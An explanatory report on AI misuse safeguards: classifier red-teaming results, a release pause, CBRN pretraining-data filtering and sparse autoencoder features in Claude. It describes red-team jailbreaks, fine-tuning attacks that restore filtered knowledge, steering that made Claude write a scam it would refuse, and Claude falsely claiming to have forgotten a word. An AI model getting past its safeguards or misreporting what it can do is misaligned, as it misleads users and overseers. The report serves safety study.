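The final system needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and almost 30 times less than the earlier pair. Its refusal rate of one request in 2,000 comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a new system runs alongside the live service.

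The savings are better established than the gain in security. Red teamers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours. A weakness counts as serious if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the helpful-only model's detail. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries, and the top of that range is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. Outside the bounty programme, expert red teamers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

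### The pause on new releases

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the quoted passage, he doesn't specify whether the problem lies in the weapons classifiers or in filters for other misuse, such as hacking.

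In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which is separate from the pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei gave no date for resuming general releases.

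## Removing weapons knowledge from training data and finding concepts inside Claude

Classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, so an attacker who gets past them or steals the model's weights can still reach it. Anthropic has also tried to keep models from learning that knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues, including Mosconi, removed documents about CBRN weapons from the pretraining text and trained models from scratch on the rest.

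### Scoring and dropping documents

A classifier scored each document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, and the team dropped every document that scored above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the dangerous text, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology.

To measure the effect of filtering, the team pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of documents. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse because it had less training data.

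The team tried several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list of CBRN terms. Another compared the predictions of an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful text, and treated a document as probably harmful if the specialised model predicted it much better. The two best classifiers relied on a constitution, a set of written rules. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with those rules, and the other was a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on labelled examples as in the Constitutional Classifiers work.

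The team compared them by F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so the team used the slightly less accurate small model.

Both scores come from synthetic documents. Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. A helpful-only version wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Real documents are more varied, and harmful ones are much rarer. A classifier that catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.94 on an evenly split test. If only one document in a thousand were harmful, about 98%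 of the documents it flagged would be harmless. The team did read some of the real documents its classifier had flagged and found that they matched what it wanted to remove.

The synthetic scores were a poor guide in one case. The prompted Sonnet classifier had come first on the synthetic documents, but when the team added it as a second step after the small classifier, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not convey a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help either, so the team used the small classifier alone.

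### What the 33% reduction means

The main result is a 33% reduction in performance on WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it:

- margin above guessing, unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- margin above guessing, filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- relative reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

The absolute drop is 2.9 points, or about three questions in every hundred. The reported uncertainty of ±0.4 points on each score is too small to explain the drop, but it means the relative reduction could be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

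The unfiltered model also knew little. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it would have needed to know only about 12% of them to score 33.7%. The filtered model would have needed to know about 8% for its score. The team describes the model only as medium-sized. The result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a much more knowledgeable model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which is better than either of Anthropic's models did on its weapons questions. Some of the 8.7 points may therefore reflect cues in the wording. Filtering wouldn't remove those cues, so it may have removed more than a third of the actual knowledge. But the 33% comes from one of several thresholds, and the team apparently chose that one by looking at the same tests, so a fresh test might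 show a smaller effect.

At that threshold, filtering caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. The team left for future work the question of how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting the missing material in a prompt.

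### Larger effects in other studies

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran both tests on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version added a second step for the last part of the training data, in which a small classifier decided which blocked documents to restore. Unlike Anthropic's unsuccessful second step, this classifier was fine-tuned on labelled examples, some of them from experts. That fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that examples work better than a prompt.

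The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the biology test that didn't let them compare the answer options. Filtering left their general knowledge about the same. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text improved their biology scores but left them well below the unfiltered model. This attack ran for 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred.

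Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could continue longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless.

Dropping whole documents can waste useful text, and it can miss a short dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to remove medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge, while keeping biology. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict it.

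Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. A model can apparently learn to decline questions about a subject without detailed knowledge of it.

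That may not hold for other kinds of harm. Earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

### The objection that models can look things up

A model can still look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

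O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their models' weights private, which could give only trusted scientists access to a database of sensitive material. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the topic at length, giving classifiers more text in which to detect misuse.

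The first reply works for a single fact that is easy to find. It is weaker when a model can read many papers, work out which details matter and explain them to a beginner, because beginners lack that help. The other two replies depend on the company controlling access to the model, so they don't work for open-weight models.

Readers of *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* raised a related objection, that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from general science. O'Brien also wrote there that Anthropic's results were similar to his team's and hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. Rathi and Radford accept that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses, and their largest model was far too small to settle the question.

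Anthropic has since decided that filtering is not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to make a substantial difference would probably have removed a lot of useful science too. The company prefers its classifiers, which it can update when a new attack appears.

Other companies do filter training data, but outsiders can't easily judge the results. OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity material from an open-weight model's training data. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

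### Sparse autoencoders and Claude 3 Sonnet

Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens as medical using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then publicly available. Until then, researchers had used the method mostly on small models, and it was unclear whether it would work on a large one.

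The paper credits Mosconi and seven others with finding the features relevant to safety. Jack Lindsey, one of those seven, led the steering experiments that tested what such features do. Mosconi's part is easy to miss because the paper's suggested citation omits him and three other authors.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that concepts correspond to directions in the model's activity rather than to single neurons. A space with many dimensions can contain far more directions that are almost perpendicular to each other than it has dimensions, so a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

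A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its first layer, the encoder, takes x, the list of numbers Claude has computed for a token, and calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature, setting negative values to zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to make a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of this loss:

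‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much that matters.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 1, and every direction has length 1. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5 reconstructs x exactly, for a loss of 5. Two features along the axes, with strengths 3 and 4, also reconstruct x exactly, but the loss is 7, so training favours the single feature.

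The penalty also causes the autoencoder to underestimate feature strengths, a side effect called shrinkage. Reducing the single feature's strength from 5 to 4.5, for example, adds 0.25 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.5. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

They trained autoencoders of three sizes on activity from the middle of the model. Many features turned out to be dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens:

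| Features | Share dead | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

Larger autoencoders found finer distinctions. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. The team estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one dedicated to something mentioned once in a billion tokens. This is a serious limitation for work on weapons, where the most important details are likely to be rare.

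### Evidence from steering

The text that activates a feature suggests what the feature represents, but doesn't show that the model uses it. The team tested this by steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. They changed only that feature in the reconstruction of the model's activity, left the part the reconstruction missed unchanged, and let the later layers run as usual.

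One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. With that feature set to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code. Raising it made Claude report an error in correct code, and setting it to a strongly negative value made Claude overlook a real error.

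These tests are good evidence that the features affect Claude's behaviour, because the team had interpreted the features only from the text that activated them. But most of the interesting effects required feature strengths well outside the normal range, so the tests don't show how much a feature matters in an ordinary conversation.

### Features relevant to safety

Because there were millions of features to search, the team mostly ran prompts on a chosen topic and looked at which features became active. They often added contrasting prompts to rule out features that responded to something else, such as punctuation. They found features for insecure code, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons.

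Steering some of these features changed whether Claude behaved safely. Raising the scam-email feature made it write a scam it would normally have refused. In another test, Claude was asked to forget a word and claimed it had, although it can't forget on request. Raising a feature for internal conflict, or one for honesty, made it admit it still remembered the word.

Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features. A model that has read about lying will probably represent lying, but that doesn't mean it lies. They also said they had not shown that any of the features was useful for safety. They hoped later work would show which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on CBRN weapons, but they didn't test this.

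### Misleading names and the method's later standing

Feature names can make the findings seem more certain than they are. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in the paper's longer list of safety features. For the four simple features the team checked in detail, strong activations matched the descriptions well, but weak ones often came from loosely related text. The team also had trouble measuring how often a feature stays inactive on text that fits its name.

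The paper's main text describes one weapons feature as related to producing biological weapons, while the appendix describes it as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". A monitor based on this feature might flag a public-health article as readily as a request for help producing a weapon.

How strongly a feature activates can also be a poor guide to how much it affects Claude's answer. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that most affected its answer.

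To guard against unreliable feature names, Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions scored poorly on an automatic check, and generally required at least two medical features to be strongly active before labelling a token as medical. They used the autoencoder only to label a sample, then trained a linear probe to filter the full dataset. They did this partly because the probe needed much less compute, and partly because research from 2025 had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at classification, though still useful for discovering concepts.

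A linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, had not expected a feature for internal conflict to be active when Claude pretended to forget a word.
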